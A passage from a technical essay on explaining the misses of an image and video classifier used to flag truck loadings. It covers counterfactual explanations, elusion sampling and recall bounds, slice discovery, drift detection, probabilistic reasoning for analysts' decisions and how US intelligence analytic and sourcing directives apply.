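The hypothetical truck search has the same problem. It leaves about 98.8% of clips unflagged, so a single patch of bare ground beside the tailgate would seem sufficient for "not flagged" about as often. The patch would also pass the necessity test in many clips, because changing it and the patches around it into a person with a box could produce a flag.

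Chockler and Halpern solve this by considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and by requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the most likely tumour sites. An archive could likewise consider only clips with a truck at the bay. If the system flags 40% of those, one patch of ground is sufficient only about 60% of the time. To reach 95%, the explanation would have to cover most of the places where someone loading the truck could stand, which is much closer to what an analyst would accept as a reason.

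Knowledge of the subject can shorten the explanation of a low score. If tumours have a minimum size, it is enough to rule out a tumour at each point on a grid spaced more closely than that size. If anyone carrying a box would be at least 40 pixels wide and tall, the software could check points 30 pixels apart and ignore the sky.

These explanations are harder to compute than to define. Most tools rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the top of the list, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel clearly comes first. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that computes approximate explanations by covering parts of the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) extends this work to sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary. Kelly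 and colleagues found such explanations less informative for negative results, so they turned to altered images.

### Checking the suggested change

Any of several changes may be enough. In the linear example, either carrying or the tailgate would be enough, as would many combinations. Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about a picture of a cat, where the ears and nose might explain the label, but so might the tail and hind paws. Showing only one change suggests that it was the only obstacle, so it would be better to show two or three alternatives, starting with the one the analyst can check most easily.

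A change may also be adversarial, meaning that it exploits a quirk of the classifier without adding anything a person would recognise as evidence. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) found many more adversarial changes after removing the step that keeps images realistic. One way to detect them is to run the altered image through a second, independently trained classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a measure that discards changes the second classifier doesn't respond to. An archive should keep these changes but label them separately, since they may reveal why its own classifier missed the clip.

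Common quality scores are a poor substitute. The same 2026 paper argues that scoring closeness to the original favours many small changes scattered across the image, which tell the user nothing. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) warns that a standard realism score can be too favourable because the altered and original images share most of their pixels. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found generally weak correlations between standard measures and people's ratings on three datasets.

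Even a realistic change that passes these tests only describes the classifier. "The system would have flagged this clip if it had detected someone carrying a box" doesn't establish whether anyone in the yard was carrying one. With the truck detector at 0.9, an output of 0.25 from the carrying detector would have been enough to flag the clip. An output that low isn't strong evidence of carrying, and a coat over someone's arm might have produced it.

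### Missing evidence or a failed detector

An output of 0.1 for carrying has at least three possible explanations, and the analyst should respond differently to each.

| What happened | What the clip shows | How to test it | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody carried anything | A clear view of the tailgate, with nobody there | The detector responds to people carrying things in similar clips | Leave the clip unflagged |
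| Someone carried boxes out of view | The truck blocks the camera | Covering or brightening parts of the frame makes no difference | Look for another camera or a record |
| Someone carried boxes in view | People with boxes, perhaps small or in the dark | The output rises when software enlarges or brightens the area | Treat the clip as a miss and check similar ones |

Research on images includes examples of the last two. Goyal and colleagues describe a classifier that misidentified a red-winged blackbird, probably because the red spot on its wing wasn't clearly visible. The explanation copied in a red spot from another picture. In this case, the photograph lacked the evidence. Kelly and colleagues show a brain scan that a classifier labelled "no tumour" although a human annotator had marked a tumour in it, so the evidence was there. A counterfactual that adds the missing feature can look much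 the same in both cases.

The analyst should therefore start by looking at the place and time the counterfactual identifies. If she can't tell what is there, she can test the detector on clips from the same camera and hour of day in which people have confirmed that someone is carrying something. If there are no such clips, she can use software to paste a person with a box into the frame, although the detector may respond to the pasted edges or fail because the lighting doesn't match.

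A low output is weaker evidence of absence when the detector misses more real cases. Suppose half of all clips with a truck at a loading bay show someone carrying something. The detector wrongly flags 5% of the other clips, and it catches 90% of real cases by day but only 30% at night. If it doesn't flag a daytime clip, the probability that someone was carrying something falls from 50% to about 10%. For a night clip, the probability falls only to about 42%, so the analyst has learned little from the low output and shouldn't report that nobody loaded the truck.

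If the detector missed people in the dark at Gate 4, it has probably missed them on other nights too, so correcting only this clip's score would leave the others unflagged. Archive staff could brighten the night footage and process it again, or retrain the detector with examples from that camera. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.44 would flag this clip, but it would also flag clips of trucks with nobody near them.

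## Estimating what was missed when nobody knows to ask

An analyst can ask a why-not question only about a clip they expected the system to flag. In the hypothetical truck search, the system left 40 loadings unflagged, and analysts won't ask about loadings they don't know exist.

Searchers are poor judges of how much they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%, but the results looked good because 79% of what they retrieved was relevant.

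To estimate how many relevant items a classifier missed, somebody has to look at unflagged items. Checking the flagged ones more carefully doesn't help. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections with identical flagged items. In one of them, every unflagged item is relevant. Someone who labels only flagged items sees the same thing in both collections, so those labels can't put any useful limit on the number of misses.

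### The elusion test

Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents to their opponents have a standard way to estimate what they missed. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document review, describes drawing a random sample of the documents the lawyers don't plan to review or hand over and having people judge which are relevant. The relevant share of the sample estimates the elusion rate, the share of all unflagged items that are relevant.

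In the truck search, the true elusion rate is 40 of 98,842, or 0.04%. That sounds excellent, but loadings are so rare that a system that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.2%. Recall is more informative:

estimated recall = relevant flagged items / (relevant flagged items + unflagged items × relevant share of the sample).

Suppose staff view 1,500 random unflagged clips, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. A sample of that size contains 0.6 missed loadings on average, and about 54% of the time it contains none, which makes the estimated recall 100%. If staff find one, the estimate is 66 misses and the estimated recall falls to 71%, so the sample can't produce the true recall of 80%. If they find two, the estimate is 132 misses and a recall of 55%.

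*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that small samples can make recall look perfect when it isn't, which gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to keep the sample small.

It is safer to report how bad the recall could be. If a share *q* of the unflagged clips is relevant, the probability of finding none in *n* random clips is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

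*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,500 clips yield no finds, the upper limit is 0.2%, or about 198 misses. Recall could therefore be as low as 160 / (160 + 198), or about 45%.

Showing that recall is at least 80% would require viewing a sample of about 6,960 clips, or 116 hours of footage, and finding no loadings. If the pool held 40 misses, a sample that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. Choosing clips more cleverly might reduce this work, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that there is a limit. By their formula, any audit that offers the same guarantee and passes at least 95% of the time when there are no misses requires viewing an average of at least about 2,170 unflagged clips in that case.

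Legal practice has sometimes relied on a fixed sample size instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the sample size needed to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In this archive, 2% of the unflagged clips would be 1,977, almost ten times the total number of loadings. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to quoting a sample's margin of error as if it were the margin of error for recall.

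These calculations assume that viewers recognise every loading in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, and recall could be as low as 39%. Mixing known loadings into the sample would show how many the viewers catch and make them less inclined to assume that every clip is irrelevant.

Recall also measures the share of relevant items found, not how much information they contain. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a recall target can force people to keep screening when more evidence wouldn't change the answer. The 40 missed clips might all show a truck the analyst already knows about, or one of them might show a truck that would change the analyst's conclusion.

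### Misses at other steps

An elusion test of the unflagged clips measures the classifier's misses, but analysts miss items too. If an analyst wrongly dismisses 16 of the 160 real loadings among the flagged clips, the whole search finds 144 of 200 loadings, or 72% instead of 80%. Sampling unflagged clips would not reveal this loss, but a sample of 300 from the 1,014 dismissed clips would contain about five of the 16 loadings.

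In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, shows how large the effect can be. In his hypothetical case, reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. Samples from each group give these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
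|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Using only the unread sample, recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Differences this large occur in practice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) compared two tools in Irish litigation. Grossman and Cormack took part in the study and built one of the tools. According to Forrest, the study's elusion-only estimates were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from all the groups in five instances, including one of 91% against 55%. Forrest also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample gave 100% recall, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. Cameron, in *Gen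 AI TAR*, reports that this study used 45,004 documents and a 24-person review team. Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

Steps before the classifier can also lose relevant items. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keyword search, a classifier and human reviewers each find 70% of the relevant documents they are given, together they find only 34%. In an archive, if a date filter keeps 90% of the loadings, the classifier flags 80% of those and analysts recognise 90% of the flagged ones, final recall is 65%. The sample should therefore come from the full catalogue, including clips that a filter removed or the software couldn't process.

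### Sampling where misses are more likely

A random sample spends most of its viewing time on clips with very low scores. Stratified sampling divides the unflagged clips into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. For each stratum, the estimated number of misses is

stratum size × misses found / clips viewed,

and the total is the sum over strata. Multiplying by each stratum's size prevents the heavier sampling from biasing the total.

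Suppose 2,000 unflagged clips scored just below the threshold and contain 30 of the 40 misses. If staff view 500 of these and 1,000 of the other 96,842, they can expect to find seven or eight missed loadings. Viewing 1,500 clips drawn at random from all the unflagged ones would take the same 25 hours, but they could expect to find fewer than one. Splitting the sample also reduces the typical error in the estimated number of misses from about 51 to about 32, and gives the analyst some real loadings to look at.

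But this method easily overlooks clips that the classifier missed by a wide margin. The sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the other ten misses, so the estimate would usually be about 30 misses and a recall of 84%. The worst-case recall is also lower, at 33% compared with 45% for the simple random sample. If the sample of 1,000 contains no misses, the large stratum could still contain about 290, which would reduce recall to 33% even if staff knew the other 30 exactly.

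Staff can define strata without using the classifier's score. For example, they could sample more heavily from night footage, a newly installed camera, or clips that a different search method ranks highly. This can uncover misses that the classifier scored near zero.

Records allow a much quicker test. If the gate log lists loadings, staff can pick 60 entries at random, find the corresponding clips and count how many the system flagged. If it flagged 48, the estimated recall is 80%, and at 95% confidence it is at least about 70%. This takes about an hour of viewing and gives a much better limit than 25 hours of random sampling did. But the 60 loadings must be typical of all loadings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set the same requirement for tests with known relevant items, and warn that items found by reviewing flags don't meet it. Logged loadings may not meet it either, because an unrecorded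 loading at 3 a.m. may be harder to see and more important to the analyst. If the system also uses the gate log to score clips, the estimate will be too high.

### Comparing two searches of the same files

Another way to find misses is to have people search independently of the classifier. In *Exploratory Analysis of Highly Heterogeneous Document Collections*, Maiya, Thompson and colleagues (2013) did this with 30,128 files from the workstation drives of about 11 people. The task was to find files about one military technology, which the researchers could not name.

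The researchers' classifier found 18 files, all relevant. Two analysts using keyword searches found the same 18 and named 12 more, of which an expert confirmed seven. The analysts' search took about 14 person-hours, while the classifier took seconds. The researchers later found the seven missed files in under 30 minutes with the system's other tools, including filters for report type and folder and a search for characteristic terms.

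The classifier's recall was therefore 18 of the 25 known files, or 72%. Maiya and colleagues attribute most of its misses to a shortage of positive training examples, of which they had only 51 because of what they call political complications. That explanation is reasonable for most of the files, but one was a figure with no accompanying text, and more examples would probably not have helped a text classifier find it. Another missed file was a five-sentence email that the expert considered critical.

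Nobody knows how many relevant files both searches missed. The researchers only estimated that the other 30,098 files were unrelated. If staff had checked 1,500 of those at random and found nothing relevant, the rest could still have included about 60 relevant files, so the two searches together might have found only 25 of about 85.

Overlap between searches can give an estimate of recall without a random sample. If two searches are independent, the share of one search's results that the other also found estimates the other's recall. Here the analysts found all 18 of the classifier's files, which puts their estimated recall at 100%. That estimate may be too high, because both searches relied on words in the files and could miss the same scanned page or badly worded note. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more developed estimate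 of population size to decide when reviewers can stop. An archive should combine searches that work in different ways, such as a visual classifier and a gate log, and still sample the files that none of them found.

### From missed clips to a general explanation

Staff can run the checks for a known missing item on each miss they find, but 30 separate diagnoses don't tell an analyst which other searches to distrust. Slice discovery looks for groups of similar items on which a classifier fails unusually often. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) calls a feature an error attribute when

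*e*(*S*y,attr) ≫ *e*(*S*y,¬attr),

where *e* is the error rate, *S*y,attr contains the items of class *y* that have the feature, and *S*y,¬attr contains those that don't. For missed loadings, *y* is "loading" and the error rate is the share missed.

Suppose the archive knows of 190 loadings, including 30 that the system missed.

| Time of day | Flagged | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20 | 20 | 50% |
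| Day | 140 | 10 | 7% |

Explaining misses requires comparing them with successes. All 30 missed clips show a truck, but the 160 flagged clips do too, so the truck doesn't explain the misses.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to find such groups without choosing the feature in advance:

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images and record its errors.
2. Compute an embedding for each image with a vision-language model.
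3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class.
4. Compress the results and group similar ones.
5. Show a collage from each group to a vision-language model, which describes it in five words, most important first.

The subtraction makes the grouping depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. In a simplified example, suppose an embedding has one number for "truck" and one for "darkness". If loadings average (0.9, 0.3) and a night clip has (0.9, 0.8), the remainder is (0, 0.5). The truck values cancel, so the software groups the clip with other dark scenes.

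The name a model gives a group may be plausible but wrong. If most of the night loadings come from Gate 4, the problem could be darkness or that gate's camera. Staff can find out which by checking night loadings at other gates and daytime loadings at Gate 4.

Some groups also have many misses by chance. If the system misses 20% of loadings at random, a group of five has about a 6% chance of including three or more misses, so a search through 100 such groups would find about six like this. Staff should therefore test the named group on new members. For example, they could use the gate log to find 20 more night loadings and check whether the system flagged them. If it missed ten, the group is almost certainly a real problem, because a system that misses 20% at random would miss that many only about 0.3% of the time.

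The analyst can then see a general explanation: "This system often misses loadings at night. In a recent check, it missed 10 of 20." She knows to search night footage another way, even if she has no particular clip in mind.

*GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to object detection. It statistically tests possible failure patterns on individual objects rather than whole images. This matters when a detector finds the driver but misses someone half hidden by the tailgate in the same frame. These methods work on still images. For video, staff would also need to compare features such as the length of each loading, because a system that samples few frames may miss short ones.

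Slice discovery groups errors from an existing collection, so it can find only failures that the collection contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this criticism and notes that the groups are often incoherent. Its own method actively explores possible failures in models that generate images from text. Archive staff could similarly stage loadings in conditions that their labelled footage lacks, such as heavy snow.

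After staff retrain the classifier on the misses they found, they need a new sample to measure its recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that reusing the old labels would invalidate the guarantee, because those labels helped shape the system being tested. Comparing several settings also requires a larger sample for each. With separate samples, showing an elusion rate below 1% takes 299 clips with no misses for one setting, but 528 per setting for ten settings chosen in advance.

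### Detecting model drift

A recall estimate describes the footage and the classifier at the time of the test. Drift can lower recall afterwards without causing any visible error.

Changes in the number of flags are an early warning. Suppose the archive receives 10,000 clips a week and the system normally flags about 116, usually within about 20 of that. A drop to 70 is very unlikely to be chance, but it could mean that fewer trucks came. If the gate log lists the usual number of trucks, staff should suspect the system. They should also check each camera's count separately, since a failure at one gate may barely change the total.

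Rescoring a fixed set of old clips each week helps identify why the scores of new clips have fallen. If the old clips' scores have changed, somebody has changed the software. If they have stayed the same, the footage or the activity in it has changed.

Staff can also detect drift by comparing explanations over time. The carrying detector's average contribution to the scores of known loadings might fall from 0.18 to 0.08 after the depot introduces dark uniforms. Staff should include missed loadings in this average, because flagged clips all scored high enough to pass the threshold and may show little change even as more loadings fall below it.

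None of these signals measures recall, and random elusion samples are too slow to measure it every week. Finding no loadings among 100 unflagged clips is still consistent with an elusion rate of up to 3%, far above anything likely in the truck search. Combining 15 weeks of samples gives the 0.2% limit again, but that limit applies to the 15-week average and could miss a failure in the latest week.

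Checking logged loadings is faster. If staff check 20 a week and recall is still 80%, the system should flag about 16. It would flag eight or fewer by chance in only about one week in 10,000, so staff should investigate immediately if that happens. They would still need occasional random samples to look for drift in loadings that nobody logs.

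## Deciding what to report, pursue or drop

Early in DARPA's explainable AI programme, its manager, David Gunning, met US intelligence analysts to find out how much it mattered that their tools were opaque. He told TechTalks that one analyst said algorithms recommended items for her to investigate, but she had to put her own name on any recommendation that went forward and would take the blame if it was a mistake.

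The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. The directive explicitly holds staff accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. It also requires that they be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace a system's findings when appropriate.

The analyst can report each flagged item as evidence, spend more time or resources pursuing it, or drop it. An explanation is useful here if it helps her choose correctly and defend the choice later.

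### What analysts ask for

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts, asking each to describe one memorable task from start to finish. Four described recording their judgments and caveats, with an audit trail back to the original reports. Four also relied on colleagues to challenge their hypotheses before publishing. The researchers inferred from these interviews, which were about analysis in general, that an AI system should provide evidence for each output and a view of its own processes.

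They also warn that analysts learn what is normal by reading reports, and automation can take that reading away. If software extracts the names and nobody reads the reports, analysts may become worse at noticing anything odd. An analyst who sees only flagged clips of a yard has the same problem, because she never learns what the yard normally looks like.

Police staff have somewhat different priorities. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) report that Dutch police employees who use a text classifier cared a great deal about whether explanations were usable and useful, and less about whether they were interpretable. Participants in *Towards user-centred design of AI-assisted decision-making in law enforcement* wanted people to validate AI's outputs and to review inputs it might struggle to interpret. Europol's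 *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025) argues that requirements differ strongly between uses, and between officers and the people their decisions affect.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence of what analysts need to know about a search tool. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) recruited ten analysts from the UK police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. Each analyst questioned a system called Pan to work out who owned a phone that had sent the message "I'll buy the gun". All ten saw a graph of the people, phones and companies behind each answer, but only five could also read about the purpose and limits of each search.

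Those limits were easy to misunderstand. When asked for connections between two people, Pan searched for the shortest path and stopped after three links. One analyst first assumed that no path existed if Pan found none, but read the description and corrected the mistake within seconds. Another, who had no description, assumed that a search for "connections" returned every indirect link, and later discounted an important suspect.

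All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis, but those with the descriptions reached it faster. They also misunderstood the system less often (p = 0.005) and had fewer gaps of over three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They did not understand the case itself significantly better. These figures are tentative because the study had only five people per group and one scenario. The researcher who operated Pan for everyone also knew who had the descriptions. Still, the mistakes show that an analyst can understand every item on the screen but be wrong about what the search left out.

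### Evidence to inspect, or a reason to trust the score

Suppose an explanation reads "Two people carry boxes to a truck, seconds 20 to 40". The analyst can play those seconds and judge for herself what they show, or she can find the explanation sensible and trust the score more without watching. Of the two, only watching the footage can give her evidence for a claim about the truck.

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, directs analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. The source's relevance should be clear to anyone who looks it up, or the report must explain it. The footage meets this test because a reader who opens it at second 20 will see the people and the boxes. A saliency map instead gives the reader information about the classifier, by showing what affected its score.

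Analysts can cite the classifier too. According to Federal News Network, a standard that ODNI issued in December 2024 covers citations of AI services, including classification models, in open-source intelligence. GovCIO's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* adds that the guidance lets analysts cite scores along with how a system determined them. Such a citation is useful because readers can see how the analyst found the clip. But a score of 0.71 is evidence of loading only to the extent that the system's track record supports it.

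An analyst who trusts a score because its explanation sounds right also counts the same evidence twice. If the explanation cites boxes that helped a clip reach the threshold, the odds that the flag is correct already include them. She gets new evidence only by checking whether the boxes are in the clip.

An explanation can give an analyst a good reason to trust a score less. For example, it might show that a system told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, a case Gunning describes in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*. Justifying more trust is harder, because a sensible-looking reason may not reflect how the system produced the score, and even one that does may accompany a false alarm. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study that found trust in military AI varied with the information on the interface, among other things. If so, a designer can raise trust by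 changing the interface without making the flags more accurate.

The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre for intelligence analysis, set out to ask analysts how they perceive trust in recommendations and how a system's design could express it (*Communicating Trust in Recommended Articles to Analysts*, 2025). To make a decision about a single clip, though, the analyst needs a probability.

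### From a flag to a decision

In the hypothetical truck search, a flag by itself has odds of 160 to 998, or about a 14% chance of being right.

The analyst plays the snippet that the explanation cites and checks whether someone carries goods to the truck. Suppose 90% of true flags pass this check, and so do 20% of false ones, perhaps because people are unloading the truck and the snippet is ambiguous. As in the probability model for video labels, new evidence multiplies the odds:

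new odds = old odds × P(evidence | true flag) / P(evidence | false flag).

The check multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, from 0.16 to 0.72, which is a probability of about 42%.

Next she looks for a weighbridge ticket showing that the truck left heavier than it arrived. Suppose that, among flags that passed the first check, 80% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones have such a ticket. A ticket is ten times as likely for a true flag as for a false one, so finding one raises the odds that the flag is true to 7.2 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

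Whether 88% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If reporting a false loading costs *F* and failing to report a real one costs *M*, she should report when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false report is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 75%. A clip that has passed only the snippet check is below that, so she should pursue it. A clip that also has a ticket is ready to report.

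| What the analyst knows | True flags | False flags | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 160 | 998 | 14% | Play the snippet |
| Snippet fails the check | 16 | 798 | 2% | Drop |
| Snippet passes | 144 | 200 | 42% | Pursue: look for a ticket |
| Snippet passes, ticket found | 115 | 16 | 88% | Report |
| Snippet passes, no ticket | 29 | 184 | 14% | Drop, unless another source is available |

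Analysts can also use the rule to decide how much effort a clip deserves. If a missed report counts as a loss of 1 and a false report as a loss of 3, then at 42%, dropping the clip has an expected loss of 0.42, and reporting it immediately has an expected loss of 0.58 × 3 = 1.74. Looking for the ticket and then following the table has an expected loss of 0.22, plus the effort of the search. The search is therefore worthwhile if that effort counts for less than about a fifth of a missed report.

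For a clip that failed the snippet check, the same search would be pointless because it couldn't change her decision. Even if she found a ticket, the probability would rise only from 2% to 17%, which is still too low to report.

The 16 true flags that fail the check and the 29 without a ticket are real loadings that the system found and the analyst dropped. She would keep more of these clips if false reports were less harmful. Someone with authority over the reports should decide in advance how many dropped loadings are as bad as one false report, because an analyst who alone takes the blame for false reports has a reason to set the threshold too high.

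The rates in these calculations must come from flagged clips. False flags are unusually hard to distinguish from true ones, since the classifier has already mistaken them for relevant clips. Suppose staff instead measured the snippet check on random clips from the archive, where people rarely carry anything, and only 2% of the irrelevant ones passed. The ratio would seem to be 45 instead of 4.5, and the analyst would believe that passing the check had raised the probability to 88%, when the correct figure was 42%.

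Explanations can make the starting odds more accurate if staff track which reasons tend to be wrong. Suppose only three of the last 60 flags that depended on a depot sign were correct. The odds that the next such flag is correct are then 3 to 57, and even if the snippet check works as well as usual on these clips, passing it raises the probability only to about 19%. This is a sound way to let an explanation affect trust in a score because it relies on how earlier flags turned out rather than how convincing the reason sounds.

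### When the second record comes from the same video

Suppose the analyst finds no ticket, only a yard log entry reading "Truck loaded, Gate 4" that a guard typed while watching the same camera. This entry is weaker corroboration than a ticket would be because it relies on the same camera.

The guard will tend to make the same mistakes as the analyst. If the camera angle makes unloading look like loading, both will see loading. In the worst case, the guard records a loading for every clip that passes the snippet check, whether the flag is true or false. The entry is then equally likely for true and false flags, so the odds don't change and the probability stays at 42%. If the guard is a little more careful and writes the entry for 90% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones, the entry multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the probability rises to 52%.

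An analyst who treats the entry as independent will multiply the odds by ten and report the clip at 88%. In the worst case, about 58 of every 100 such reports would be false, rather than the 12 she expected.

The classifier can cause a similar problem. If it used weighbridge tickets to score the clips, many false flags will have tickets, because the tickets helped get them flagged. A true flag would then be much less than ten times as likely as a false one to have a ticket. An explanation helps here by showing which sources the score used. If removing the ticket lowers the score, the analyst should not multiply by ten unless staff measured that ratio on flags from the same system.

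She should therefore ask who or what produced each record, and whether they could have seen the video, the flag or each other's notes. A summary that a language model wrote from the clip's captions is not independent evidence, however different it looks from the footage.

### What US analytic standards require

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, sets out how US intelligence agencies should write and evaluate analysis. ODNI has since amended it, with the latest approval in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) suggested it might be time to re-examine the directive now that analysts use AI tools. Directive 505 instead requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206.

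Directive 203 tells analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. For footage, this could include the age of the clip, a camera's blind spots and the chance that someone staged the scene ("denial and deception" in the directive).

It also prescribes terms for ranges of probability: "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%), with further terms for the two extremes. On this scale, an unchecked flagged clip is very unlikely to show a loading, a clip that passes the snippet check is unlikely to show one, and a clip with an independent ticket is very likely to. These terms help because few people would guess that a flagged clip with visible boxes is unlikely to show a loading.

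Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. The directive forbids stating both in the same sentence. The 88% might be based on thousands of past flags or on 20. If it is 20, she might write "Someone very likely loaded a truck at Gate 4 that afternoon", followed by "Confidence in this judgment is low because few past cases were available for comparison."

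Reports also have to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives. For example, if an analyst sees two people carrying boxes in a video, that is information. Her claim that the boxes went onto a truck and stayed there may be a judgment, and her claim that the camera's clock was right is an assumption. For each important assumption, the report should explain what would follow if it were wrong.

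The directive sets no minimum probability for reporting, and it says analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The 75% threshold is therefore best understood as a rule for presenting a clip as evidence that a loading took place. If a commander urgently needs to know about a loading that is 60% probable, the analyst can report it as "likely" and explain the doubt. Stating the doubt also reduces the harm if no loading took place, which lowers *F* and therefore the threshold.

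### A record for each reported item

Directive 206 requires a citation to give the source's originator, date and title, and an identifier that lets readers find it. It also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict one another. If a source could change or disappear, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. A classifier's score is such a source in practice, because retraining could change it.

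These rules apply to certain kinds of US intelligence reports, but any archive could base a short record on them. The example below is invented.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Someone very likely loaded a truck at Gate 4 at about 14:10 on 9 April | States the main message with a standard term |
| What the analyst saw | Clip G4-0409-1410, seconds 20–40: two people carry boxes to an open truck | Lets a reader find the original evidence |
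| Other sources | Weighbridge ticket 3381: the truck left 900 kg heavier; the scale has no link to the camera | Shows corroboration and why it is independent |
| How the clip was found | Truck-loading classifier, version 7; score 0.71, threshold 0.60; saved explanation attached | Discloses the use of AI and preserves a score that may change |
| Checks | The analyst watched the whole clip; removing seconds 20–40 lowered the score to 0.48 | Separates what she verified from what the system reported |
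| Assumptions | The camera's clock was right to within five minutes; the ticket belongs to this truck | Shows what the judgment depends on |
| Alternatives | The people were unloading; the truck gained weight elsewhere in the yard | Gives colleagues something to challenge |
| What would change the judgment | A delivery note for the same boxes, or a ticket for another truck at that time | Tells the next analyst what to look for |

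The judgment should still make sense if a reader covers the row about the classifier. If it doesn't, the analyst has probably used the classifier's score as evidence.

Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, except where security or operational reasons prevent it. It isn't clear whether an unaltered clip counts as "influenced" if a classifier selected it. Disclosing the classifier takes only one line, though, and readers would then know that the clip is not a random sample of what happened at the gate.

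Writing a full record for each of the 1,000 or so dropped flags would take far too long. Choosing a reason from a short list, such as "unloading" or "no truck", is enough to let someone else sample the dismissed clips and see which explanations repeatedly accompany false alarms.

### One line, then the evidence, then the detail

The analyst does not need all of this for every flag. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for an explanation dialogue that would let users "drill down into the explanation". A three-layer display is a simple way to do this.

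The first layer is one line beside the thumbnail, such as "Possible loading, Gate 4, 14:10: people carrying boxes, seconds 20–40. About 1 in 7 flags from this search is correct." From this line, the analyst learns what to check and how likely the flag is to be correct before checking it. Reading these lines for all 1,158 flags takes about an hour and a half, at five seconds each.

Opening the line shows the snippet, a frame with the people outlined, and any matching records beside it. Evidence against the flag belongs here too, such as a ticket showing that the truck left lighter than it arrived. Each record should be labeled with its origin, so the analyst can see, for example, that a guard wrote the yard log from the same camera. Playing 20 seconds for every flag would take another six and a half hours.

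The third layer holds the contributions to the score, the erasure tests, the model version and the settings. Most analysts will open it only for flags they doubt or are about to report. The Dutch police study supports this order because its participants valued usefulness over fully understanding the model.

A setting that could change how someone reads a result belongs next to the result, not in the third layer. Pan's limit of three links changed the meaning of "no path found", and analysts who couldn't see the limit drew the wrong conclusions. Including it in the message, as in "No path found within three links", adds only three words.

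The display could also include some unflagged clips from the same camera. These would help the analyst keep her sense of what is normal, which Hepenstal and colleagues worry analysts may lose, and she might occasionally spot something the classifier missed.

### When the search finds nothing

An analyst may want to report that something did not happen, for example that a depot stopped loading trucks in May. An empty results page is weak evidence for this, and how weak depends on the answers to why-not questions about items the classifier omitted.

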